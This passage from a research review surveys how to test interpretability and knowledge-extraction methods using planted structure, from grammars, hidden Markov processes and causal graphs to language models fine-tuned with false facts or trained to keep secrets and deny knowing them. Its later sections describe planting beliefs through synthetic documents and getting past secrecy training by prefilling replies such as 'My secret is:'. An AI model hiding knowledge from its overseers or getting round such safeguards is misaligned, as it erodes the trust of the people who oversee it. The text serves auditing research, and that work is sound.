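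| Equation and term | Trained network | Null networks, 95th percentile | Reconstruction from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, advection | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, diffusion | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers, advection | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers, diffusion | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion, advection | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion, diffusion | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

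The diffusion terms are stronger evidence than the advection terms because they could not come from the output. The last layer has to contain the output anyway, and much of the advection could come from it.

Interventions gave less consistent results. Removing the feature that best matched a quantity changed the solution mainly where that quantity was large. About 48% of the change fell in the fifth of the domain where the quantity was largest, compared with 21% to 26% for control features. Patil and colleagues had also expected these removals to make the network violate its equation more than control removals did, but they found this for some equations and the opposite for others. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points also learned feature directions that matched each other hardly better than random directions would, although the features had similar patterns of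 activity.

The experiment sets a good standard for controls, but it is an easy test of extraction. The equation was part of the training penalty, so the networks had to balance its terms, and the researchers knew which terms to look for. Patil and colleagues propose applying symbolic regression to the features next, which might let an investigator find the terms without a list of them.

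## Planting a grammar, a hidden state or a causal graph

Anyone who examines a network trained on orbits already knows Newton's law. A tester can instead invent a rule that the examiner doesn't know, such as a grammar, a process that switches between hidden states, or a graph of which variables affect which others. The tester can often also calculate exactly what an ideal observer would know after each token, which gives a probe a precise target.

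### Grammars

A context-free grammar generates text by replacing symbols until only tokens remain. It has a start symbol, other placeholder symbols (called nonterminals), tokens, and rules for replacing each placeholder. The following grammar has four rules, with S as the start symbol:

- S → A B
- A → x y
- A → x y x
- B → x x

S always becomes A B, and B always becomes x x, but A can become either x y or x y x, so the grammar generates two strings, "xyxx" and "xyxxx". In a probabilistic grammar, every rule has a probability, and the probabilities of each symbol's rules add up to 1. Here the two rules for A might each have probability ½.

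A string's parse tree records which symbol produced which tokens. In "xyxx" the third token comes from B, and in "xyxxx" it comes from A. Someone reading from left to right can't tell which until they see whether the string ends after the fourth token. The network receives only the strings, so the parse tree is the planted structure. A tester can generate many such grammars to specification. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), for example, uses a family of grammars with an adjustable number of levels, symbols per level and rules per symbol.

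Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built this kind of ambiguity into much larger grammars. The hardest have seven levels, with the start symbol at the top, three tokens at the bottom and three symbols on each level in between. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string can have up to 729 tokens. The researchers trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on these strings and confirmed that the models could complete new strings correctly most of the time.

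They then trained linear probes on the last layer to predict the symbol above each token at every level of the tree. The probes could combine activations from the whole string. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent on the hardest grammar. DeBERTa learns to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one.

| Level of the tree | Transformer trained on next tokens | DeBERTa | Untrained transformer |
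|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Second | 98 | 100 | 50 |
| Third | 95 | 96 | 45 |
| Fourth | 93 | 84 | 59 |
| Just below the start symbol | 94 | 78 | 69 |

The untrained network's 69% near the top of the tree is high, probably because few arrangements of symbols are possible there and a token's position reveals much of the answer. The trained transformer still does far better at every level. DeBERTa does worse near the top, which makes sense because it can usually fill in a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it.

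Allen-Zhu and Li also found that information about a symbol is located at the end of the stretch of tokens it produced. A probe that reads only the last token's position or its immediate neighbours can identify the symbol. The network could hardly store this information earlier, because at the third token of "xyxx", for example, it has not yet processed the final x.

The attention patterns are consistent with this. Dynamic programming, a standard way to parse such a string, works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch and then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. After the researchers subtracted the average attention for each distance, the remaining attention ran mostly from the end of one stretch to the end of the nearest stretch before it. They conclude that the network does something like dynamic programming, though they can't identify a specific version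 because there are exponentially many. Probes and average attention are both correlational, so they give much stronger evidence that the parse tree is present than of how the network builds it.

### Features that have no effect

The probes needed the correct parse of every training string, which an investigator wouldn't have. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tried sparse autoencoders instead in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained two-layer transformers on three languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a small fragment of English. All the networks produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

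In the arithmetic language, each operator comes before its operands. To complete an expression, the network has to track how many parts are still missing. The count starts at 1, an operator with two operands raises it by 1, one with three operands raises it by 2, and a digit lowers it by 1. After "plus 3", for example, the count has gone from 1 to 2 and back to 1, so one more expression is needed.

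Menon and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active exactly when this count was 1. They also found features for how deeply the brackets were nested in the bracket language, and one for each part of speech in English. These are the concepts needed to reconstruct the grammars.

Yet changing the features had little or no effect on the networks' output. The researchers gave the arithmetic network four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the counting feature at its highest value, at zero, or at the negative of its highest value. The network produced the right number of expressions every time. In the English grammar, an adjective can only come before a noun, so turning up the adjective feature should have produced more nouns, but the mix of words hardly changed.

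The arithmetic network couldn't complete the expressions without using some form of the count. Its second layer may count again from the tokens, or several SAE features may share the information. The feature is therefore a poor guide to the mechanism, though it could still lead an investigator to the correct rule of the language.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the SAEs. When they replaced the activations with the reconstructions of TopK SAEs, the arithmetic network produced valid strings 99.9% of the time if they had normalised nothing, and never if they had normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions. For English the figures were 92% and 0.4%. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that results for the same English grammar also depended on the SAE's design. The parts of speech formed clusters in the activations, but in every kind of SAE except one,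 some features for different parts of speech were active together.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training that rewards features with predictable effects. It mixes the features of two similar tokens and penalises the SAE if the network's output isn't the same mixture of the two original outputs:

penalty = distance( *g*(*λl*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*l*₂), *λg*(*l*₁) + (1 − *λ*)*g*(*l*₂) ),

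where *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the two sets of features, *g* is the rest of the network, and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, changing the adjective feature did alter the text as predicted, although the sentences became ungrammatical once the change was large.

The penalty worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this grammar, the options for what follows one of these words never change, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The penalty favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, and a dependence on context is not linear. The method also found nothing in the bracket and arithmetic languages. An investigator who used it would find a grammar's simple rules and miss the ones that depend on context.

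### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, and can at best keep a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

Suppose there are two states, P and Q. At each step the process stays where it is with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise switches, and then emits a token. In P the token is *a* with a probability of 0.8 and *b* with a probability of 0.2, and in Q these are reversed. For each state *j*, the observer calculates

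new belief(*j*) ∝ (sum over *i* of belief(*i*) × P(*i* moves to *j*)) × P(token | *j*),

and divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1.

1. The observer starts with ½ for each state, and a possible switch leaves this unchanged. The first token is *a*. Multiplying by 0.8 for P and 0.2 for Q gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the belief is now 0.8 for P and 0.2 for Q.
2. Before the second token the process may have switched. The probability of P is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and that of Q is 0.26. The second token is *b*. Multiplying by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.148 and 0.208, so the belief is 0.42 for P and 0.58 for Q.

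If the tokens had come in the opposite order, the belief in P would have been 0.58. Counting the tokens is therefore not enough, and an ideal predictor has to track the belief.

With two states, a belief is a point on a line between certainty of P and certainty of Q. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty of one state. Each token moves the possible beliefs into a smaller part of the triangle, and the next token repeats this on the result. For some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a figure that contains smaller copies of itself.

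Adam Shai and others predicted that a transformer trained on the tokens of such a process would contain this fractal. Two contexts with the same belief give the same probabilities for future tokens, so a good predictor would plausibly represent them alike. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), they calculated the fractal for a three-state process called Mess3 and trained a transformer on its tokens. They then recorded the activations at every position for all inputs and fitted a linear map from them to the true beliefs. The resulting two-dimensional picture closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match improved as the network's predictions did.

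The researchers derived the prediction from the process alone, before looking at the network, so the match is hard to dismiss as a pattern found after the fact. But they needed the true beliefs to find the right plane in the activations, and an investigator wouldn't have those.

### Several hidden processes at once

Real text presumably depends on many hidden factors at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network would track such factors together or separately. They ran five hidden processes in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations became a single token, and a start-of-text marker brought the total to 433. A token's number did not show that it combined five symbols.

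Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state. A network that kept a single belief over all 3⁵ = 243 combinations would need 242 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1. If it kept a separate belief for each process, it would need two dimensions for each, or 10 in all. The separate beliefs lose no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens.

Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activations from about 100 to 11. By the same measure, a joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions and separate beliefs 10. Linear maps recovered all five beliefs. The researchers then varied one process at a time and found that the five parts occupied nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The results were similar in a network with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint representation.

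A further experiment replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens are random can no longer treat the processes as independent, so keeping separate beliefs about each one makes predictions worse. The networks still began by compressing their activations to about 10 dimensions. They later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy when there was more noise, but stayed compressed throughout training when there was little. An investigator who correctly read a network that stayed compressed would report five independent processes, although the data contain a dependence between them.

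Shai and colleagues point out that in these experiments, the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol. The results therefore show how the network arranges this information, but not that it tracks anything beyond what predicting the next token requires.

The number of dimensions is useful for knowledge extraction because anyone can measure it without labels. Finding 11 dimensions behind 433 tokens would be good reason to suspect a simple hidden structure. Separating the five processes was harder, since the researchers had to vary one while holding the others fixed. They say that finding the processes without this control will require new tools. Sparse autoencoders may not be suitable, because they are designed to find features that are usually inactive, whereas a belief about a hidden state always has some value.

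### A hidden state in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, planted a hidden process in text that otherwise reads like normal English. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were nearly perpendicular, had unrelated meanings and did not occur together in natural text.

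The active direction followed a hidden Markov process on a ring. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters on them from scratch.

The teacher recalculated its activations from the visible text at every token, so earlier pushes could affect later tokens only through the words already written. An observer who knows the ring and the teacher's token probabilities under each of the eight pushes can therefore calculate the ideal belief exactly, using the same update as in the two-state example.

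Jerpelea also trained two control students. One learned from text that the teacher wrote without any pushes. The other learned from text written with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying in the same state, but the process could jump from any state to any other. This removed the ring while keeping it just as useful for the student to recognise the states.

A linear probe on the main student recovered the ideal belief with an *R*² of 0.49. It identified the active state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. These scores alone are weak evidence that the student had learned the planted process, because the second control reached an *R*² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining difference of 0.08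 in *R*² can reflect knowledge of the ring. Consistent with this, the difference vanished when Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

Jerpelea then looked for the ring itself by averaging the student's activations for each state. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order when plotted along their two main directions of variation, but the ring disappeared when Jerpelea used only the text before the first change. The first plot was misleading because, just after a change, the activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Averaging would then pull neighbours together even if the student did not represent the ring.

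A more targeted search still found it. Jerpelea fitted a circle, in any plane, to the averages in the order of the ring, and repeated this for all 2,520 possible orders of eight states on a ring. The true order fitted best. For both controls, it ranked somewhere in the middle.

The circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages in one of the student's later layers. That is only modestly above the mean over all orders, which must be 2/7, or about 29%, because eight points vary in seven dimensions and the fit uses two of them. The ranking is better evidence, and it also suggests that someone who didn't know the order could have found it by trying them all, but only if they already knew which state was active at each token and thought to look for a ring.

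Jerpelea calls the evidence for the ring correlational because the study didn't test whether changing the student's position on the ring changes its predictions. The study also covers only one process and one teacher. Its most useful contribution to test design is the second control, since comparing only with untouched text would have greatly overstated how much of the planted structure the student had learned.

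### Causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. To generate data, the tester draws a graph without loops and calculates each variable from its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it) plus random noise. The graph is then the answer key, and the investigator tries to recover its arrows from a network trained on the data.

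*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) used time series, in which only earlier values can affect later ones. Suppose that a river's level each day is 0.7 times yesterday's level plus 0.4 times the rainfall two days ago, plus noise. The causal graph has two arrows into today's level. A transformer that has learned to predict the level should respond only to changes in these two inputs.

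One way to look for the arrows is to check which inputs the network attends to. Another is to measure how much the prediction changes when each input changes slightly, and average the square over the data:

*G* = average of (∂ prediction / ∂ input)².

In the river example, *G* is 0.49 for yesterday's level, 0.16 for the rainfall two days ago, and 0 for every other input. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an arrow exists exactly when a quantity of this kind is above zero. The general version uses the whole predicted distribution, because a cause may affect only how much a variable fluctuates. In a trained network no value is exactly zero, so the researchers kept a fixed number of the largest values for each variable. They also replaced the gradient with a related but more stable measure, calculated by passing the prediction backwards through the network and dividing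 it among the inputs.

On simulated data, this method recovered the graph about as well as established statistical methods, or better, and it improved with more data. Attention worked well only in single-layer networks. In deeper networks it revealed little about the graph, because the positions that later layers attend to already mix information from several inputs. Yet the deeper networks had learned more, since the gradient-based method recovered complicated graphs more accurately from them than from shallow ones.

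The title overstates the transformer's role, since Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the data well enough would work. The result is also not strong evidence that looking inside a network helps, because *G* depends only on inputs and outputs. An experimenter could estimate it by changing each input slightly and recording the prediction.

### Causes and good predictors

TabPFN is a transformer trained on a vast number of artificial tables, each generated from a random causal graph. Given a new table, it predicts one column from the others. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a second network to read the graph from TabPFN's activations. This network did best on the middle layers and worse when TabPFN had random parameters. But it had 3.6 million parameters of its own and was trained on known graphs, so it may have done some of the causal reasoning itself.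 The paper found that the second network's design mattered about as much as TabPFN's activations did.

In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) read the attention directly. They generated 300 linear and 300 non-linear causal models, each with 5 to 12 variables, and checked whether the target attended more to its parents than to other variables. The table shows the AUROC for the linear models, where 0.5 is chance.

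| Layer | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By the last layer, the target's direct parents received more than three times as much attention as other variables. Variables that affected the target only through a parent received no more attention than unrelated ones.

The attention pattern doesn't show whether TabPFN recognises causes or only finds useful predictors, because the target was always the last variable in the causal order and so had no effects of its own. The best predictors of a variable generally include its effects as well as its causes. For example, a fever helps to predict an infection, although it doesn't cause one. When the target has no effects, its parents are exactly the variables needed to predict it well, so we would expect the same attention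 under either explanation. Placing the target in the middle of the graph would distinguish the two.

In the attention between the other variables, no single component distinguished causal pairs much better than chance, and a probe that combined all six components in a layer scored only 0.60 to 0.68.

Li and colleagues also intervened on TabPFN by shifting the target's attention towards variables selected using the causal graph. On data that differed from the examples in the table, this raised the AUROC of its predictions by 0.011, while a random graph gave no improvement. This small effect shows that the attention influences predictions. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that, in a newer version of the model, disabling one attention component did more damage than disabling any other on both data sets tested. The effect peaked at a different layer in each data set, so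 a component's role on one task may not carry over to another.

Under some conditions, attention has to match the graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training makes attention converge to the true graph in a one-layer transformer with a separate attention component for each parent of a variable. Earlier proofs mostly covered trees, in which no variable has more than one parent. When a variable has several parents, the components may all converge on the same one and miss the rest.

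To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues replaced next-token training with an objective that steers each component towards a different parent. They also assumed that parents always come before their children in the sequence and that each parent has a statistically distinct effect. The proof doesn't cover deep networks trained to predict the next token, so it gives no reason to expect a readable graph in a language model's attention.

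### Graphs that data can't determine

Sometimes no method could recover the graph, because different graphs produce exactly the same data. Suppose that *X* has a variance of 1 and

*Y* = 0.6 *X* + noise with a variance of 0.64.

*Y* then also has a variance of 1, and the covariance of the two is 0.6. If the arrow is reversed, so that *Y* has a variance of 1 and *X* = 0.6 *Y* + noise with a variance of 0.64, the variances and the covariance stay the same. If all the noise is normally distributed, these numbers describe the data completely, so no amount of data can show which way the arrow points.

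The same problem can arise with three variables. In the graphs *X* → *Y* → *Z*, *X* ← *Y* ← *Z* and *X* ← *Y* → *Z*, *X* and *Z* are related but become independent once *Y* is held fixed. Observational data can't distinguish these three graphs without further assumptions, but it can distinguish them from *X* → *Y* ← *Z*, where *X* and *Z* are independent until *Y* is held fixed.

Extra knowledge can settle the direction of the arrow. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) gives one condition that does this. If all effects are linear and every variable has the same noise variance, the true graph fits better than any other when there is enough data. If the noise in both variables above had a variance of 1, *Y* would have a variance of 1.36. Reversing the arrow would then require noise variances of 1.36 for *Y* and about 0.74 for *X*,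 which are not equal, so the condition fails. Experiments can also help, because changing *X* from outside affects *Y* only if the arrow points from *X* to *Y*.

For measurements over time, the order of events gives the direction of causation, but Wang and colleagues still need four assumptions. No hidden variable may create a false link between the measured ones, no variable may affect another within the same time step, and the network's input must reach far enough back to include every cause. Effects also must not cancel out exactly, as they would if rain raised a river but also led somebody to open a dam that lowered it by the same amount. When the researchers added hidden causes to the simulations, the transformer produced false arrows, and more hidden causes led to more of them. The network had correctly learned that one variable helps to predict another, but the data didn't show that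 a third variable caused both.

The answer key should therefore contain only what the data can determine. One suitable format is the partial ancestral graph, which Li and colleagues use for medical data. It allows for hidden causes and leaves an arrow's direction unspecified where the data can't determine it. In the two-variable example, an investigator would then get full marks for reporting that *X* and *Y* are linked but that the direction is unknown, and would lose marks for guessing a direction.

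A network can also contain the wrong graph even when the right one was available. Roy and Karmakar set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it carries out each step of a known causal-discovery algorithm. It matched the algorithm almost perfectly, including the algorithm's mistakes. An investigator who read the graph from this network without error would still sometimes report a different graph from the one that generated the data. To find out whether a mismatch comes from the reading or the network, the tester has to compare the investigator's report with both the algorithm's output and the true graph.

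## Training secrets and false facts into language models

A tester can fine-tune an already trained language model to add one secret or false fact. The investigator then has to find it among the many other things the model has learned, whereas a network trained only on Othello or an invented grammar has learned little else.

A tester can train a secret or a false fact into a model with example conversations or with documents. Conversations can teach a model to act on a piece of knowledge and to deny having it, so they suit secrets. Documents can lead a model to treat a false statement about the world as true.

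### False facts from synthetic documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used a three-step procedure to teach false facts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four.

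1. The researchers describe a world in which the false fact is true and list its main claims.
2. A language model thinks of documents that might mention each claim, such as textbooks or news articles, then writes and revises them.
3. The target model trains on about 40,000 of these documents, predicting each token as it did in its original training.

After such training, a model tends to mention the planted fact when answering unrelated questions, which would make the investigator's job too easy. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reduced this tendency by mixing the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also began each synthetic document with a marker, which presumably ties the tendency to the marker.

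The tester also has to check that the model does more than repeat the claim. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a fact if its behavior is consistent with that fact in many contexts. In their strictest test, they showed the model the true and false versions side by side and asked which was more likely. The model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but chose the correct law when it saw both. Less plausible planted facts scored lower on this test.

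Slocum and colleagues also gave models tasks in which the fact matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Plausible false facts mostly survived, but blatantly false ones were fragile. One model that had learned the cake fact mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still chose 450°F.

They then trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most of the planted facts as true. A stricter probe had to separate planted false facts from true statements, including true facts planted the same way. It identified most of the false facts, but missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. The probe may have partly relied on the style of the documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary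 web text. A method that relies on a quirk like this could find a planted fact but would miss knowledge learned in the usual way.

### A word the model won't say

Example conversations can teach a model something without stating it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used such conversations to train 20 models to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying it. Another language model wrote the conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user never guesses correctly. The secret word therefore never appears in the training data, and the model has to learn it from the hints.

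To read the word from the activations, the researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32 while the model was giving hints. They averaged each token's probability over the reply and discarded the tokens the model had written. For the SAE, they took the most active features and used a prepared table to translate them into words. The table below shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts.

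| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Using more elaborate prompts | 17.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, before any game | 15% |
| Writing the start of the reply, after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top candidate / top five | 35% / 75% |
| SAE, top candidate / top five | 35% / 55% |

The hints revealed the word, which confirms that the models had learned it but leaves little need to look inside them to find it. The top-five scoring is also lenient, because ten attempts can produce 50 candidates.

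### Three families of secrets

A few months later, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with three families of models. The first was a new version of Taboo with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". The second, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, received a question along with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns "gold" into "Z29sZA==". The model followed the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but was trained never to reveal it.

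Each model in the third family gave advice suited to a user of one gender. On daily iron intake, the "female" version recommended 18 mg and the "male" version 8 mg, but both denied knowing the user's gender. Their training conversations contained no statement of it.

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the knowledge. They asked the Taboo models to choose a word and hint at it, gave the Llama model new encoded instructions, and asked the gender models 400 two-choice questions whose answers depended on gender. The models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompts.

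For the Taboo and gender models, the researchers also added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. An earlier draft of the study left out this chat data, and white-box methods did unrealistically well on Taboo. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers the same problem in models with planted false facts.

The investigator was a small language model called the auditor. It received the kind of secret to look for, a prompt, the reply, and the output of one method. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored how close the best of the five came to the instruction in meaning.

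White-box methods helped the auditor on ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint. The auditor named the Taboo word 42% of the time from the reply alone and 84% of the time when it also had tokens from the logit lens. The auditor's success fell to 19% when these tokens came from the model before fine-tuning, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning that planted the word. Descriptions of SAE features raised the auditor's success at identifying gender from 52% to 85%.

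Other prompts were direct demands for the secret, which the models mostly refused. The next table shows the auditor's success rate on these prompts, in percent. Guessing would score 50 on gender.

| Extra information for the auditor | Type | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Tokens from the logit lens | White-box | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | White-box | 3 | 52 | 58 |
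| Descriptions of SAE features | White-box | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Reply after adding noise to the activations | White-box | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Reply after many examples of revealed secrets | Black-box | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Reply that begins "My secret is:" | Black-box | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The user's next message, written by the model | Black-box | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The last two methods are forms of prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of a message and the model continues it. A refusal is unlikely to follow "My secret is:", so the model tends to reveal the secret. Prefilling the user's message also works, probably because the model was trained to hide the secret only in the assistant's messages.

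Prefilling did badly on Taboo because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word. It worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. White-box methods failed on Taboo because the word was often missing from the activations. A model has to use the word to give a hint, but it can refuse a demand for the word without using it.

No white-box method was best for every secret. SAE descriptions worked well for gender, perhaps because a description can express a broad idea. The tokens most similar to the activations sometimes pointed to both genders, but they did best on the hidden instruction.

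The strong results on ordinary prompts are hard to interpret because Cywiński and colleagues tried the black-box methods only on prompts that demanded the secret. The 42% baseline for Taboo comes from a small auditor reading a single reply, and a stronger auditor with more hints would have done better. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could uncover these secrets just by talking to the models for longer.

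Prefilling ranked first mainly because the secrecy training was easy to get around. Prefilling also requires a model that can put its knowledge into words. A network that only predicts the positions of planets can't complete the sentence "The law of gravity is", so the methods might rank differently on the networks that scientists want to extract knowledge from.

### Asking a second model about the activations

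White-box methods usually produce lists of tokens or features that somebody has to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English.

For example, the tester runs a Taboo model on a prompt and records its activations at a middle layer. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the original model, then receives the question "What is the secret word in this text?" along with some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, a recorded activation *v* is added at each placeholder:

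*h*_new = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|,

where *h* is the oracle's own activation there and |*h*| is its length. The formula gives *v* the same length as *h*. If |*h*| is 10 and *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle adds (6, 8).

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about instructions that a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted the tokens just before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the original model, so the training data included none from a model with a planted secret.

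On prompts that demanded the secret, the oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. It matched or beat the best black-box method on Taboo and gender, but on the hidden instruction it did far worse than prefilling, which scored 97%.

These comparisons aren't quite even. Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 Taboo models, while the earlier figure came from three models. Cywiński and colleagues also deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64. The oracle for the hidden instruction was based on Llama 3.3, which can decode some Base64 without extra training, so the oracle may have recovered the encoded text from the activations and decoded it itself.

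The oracles were less successful with facts about people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time on the openly available models and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asking the openly available models directly worked much better, with more than 80% of answers correct. However, those models were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that they didn't store the facts very robustly.

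*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and invented details when pressed for them. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. For example, if a Taboo model has just hinted at Olympic medals, an oracle could recover the hint and guess "gold". Text inversion is less likely to explain the 21% on Taboo, because a refusal contains no clue to the word.

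Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems with better training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it about the second. A good question could not be answered from the first part's text alone. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracle still frequently made things up.

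Repeating a question helps identify unreliable answers. On Taboo, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the answers matched, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases had an answer that met this threshold. A scientist who has to test every finding in a laboratory might accept fewer answers in return for higher accuracy.

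### From secrets to facts about the world

In an earlier design, the knowledge to recover was the correct answer to a question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For addition prompts with Bob, the first digit of every trained answer was one too high, so 25 + 17 = 52. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

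The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where all three are AUROCs for identifying the correct answer. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When it trained only on easy questions and faced hard ones, it recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, this is an AUROC of about 0.79.

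A scientist would have no labelled examples to train such a probe. Mallen and colleagues also trained two methods on all the questions without labels, using correct answers only to decide which end of the scale meant "true". These methods recovered just 15% and 36% of the gap on Bob's hard questions.

The secrets also contain very little information. Gender had two options, and each word in the first Taboo study was a single token from a list of 1,000 common nouns, which made it an ideal target for the logit lens. A law of motion relates several quantities, and no single token expresses it.

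The investigators also knew that there was a secret and what kind it was. The auditor's instructions mentioned a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, and the oracle's questions contained similar hints. A scientist examining a protein model doesn't know whether it contains anything new, let alone what to ask about. Tests in which teams or AI agents look for a model's hidden habits can give investigators less information in advance.

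A Taboo model's secret word, such as "gold", is the right answer only because of how someone trained the model. Synthetic documents can plant claims about the world, but they state those claims outright, while scientists hope to find regularities that no document mentions. The Taboo and gender models are closer to that case in one respect, because they learned their secrets from examples rather than explicit statements.

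*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that already withhold information because of censorship, so it doesn't need to train secrets into them. These secrets are more natural than trained ones, but testers can only score the answers against facts that people already know.

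## Randomising the rule and controlling what the model says about itself

A method may recover one planted answer by luck, or because its developers adjusted it until it found that answer. The second Taboo study, for example, used only three secret words, and anyone who tries a new method on those models today already knows the words.

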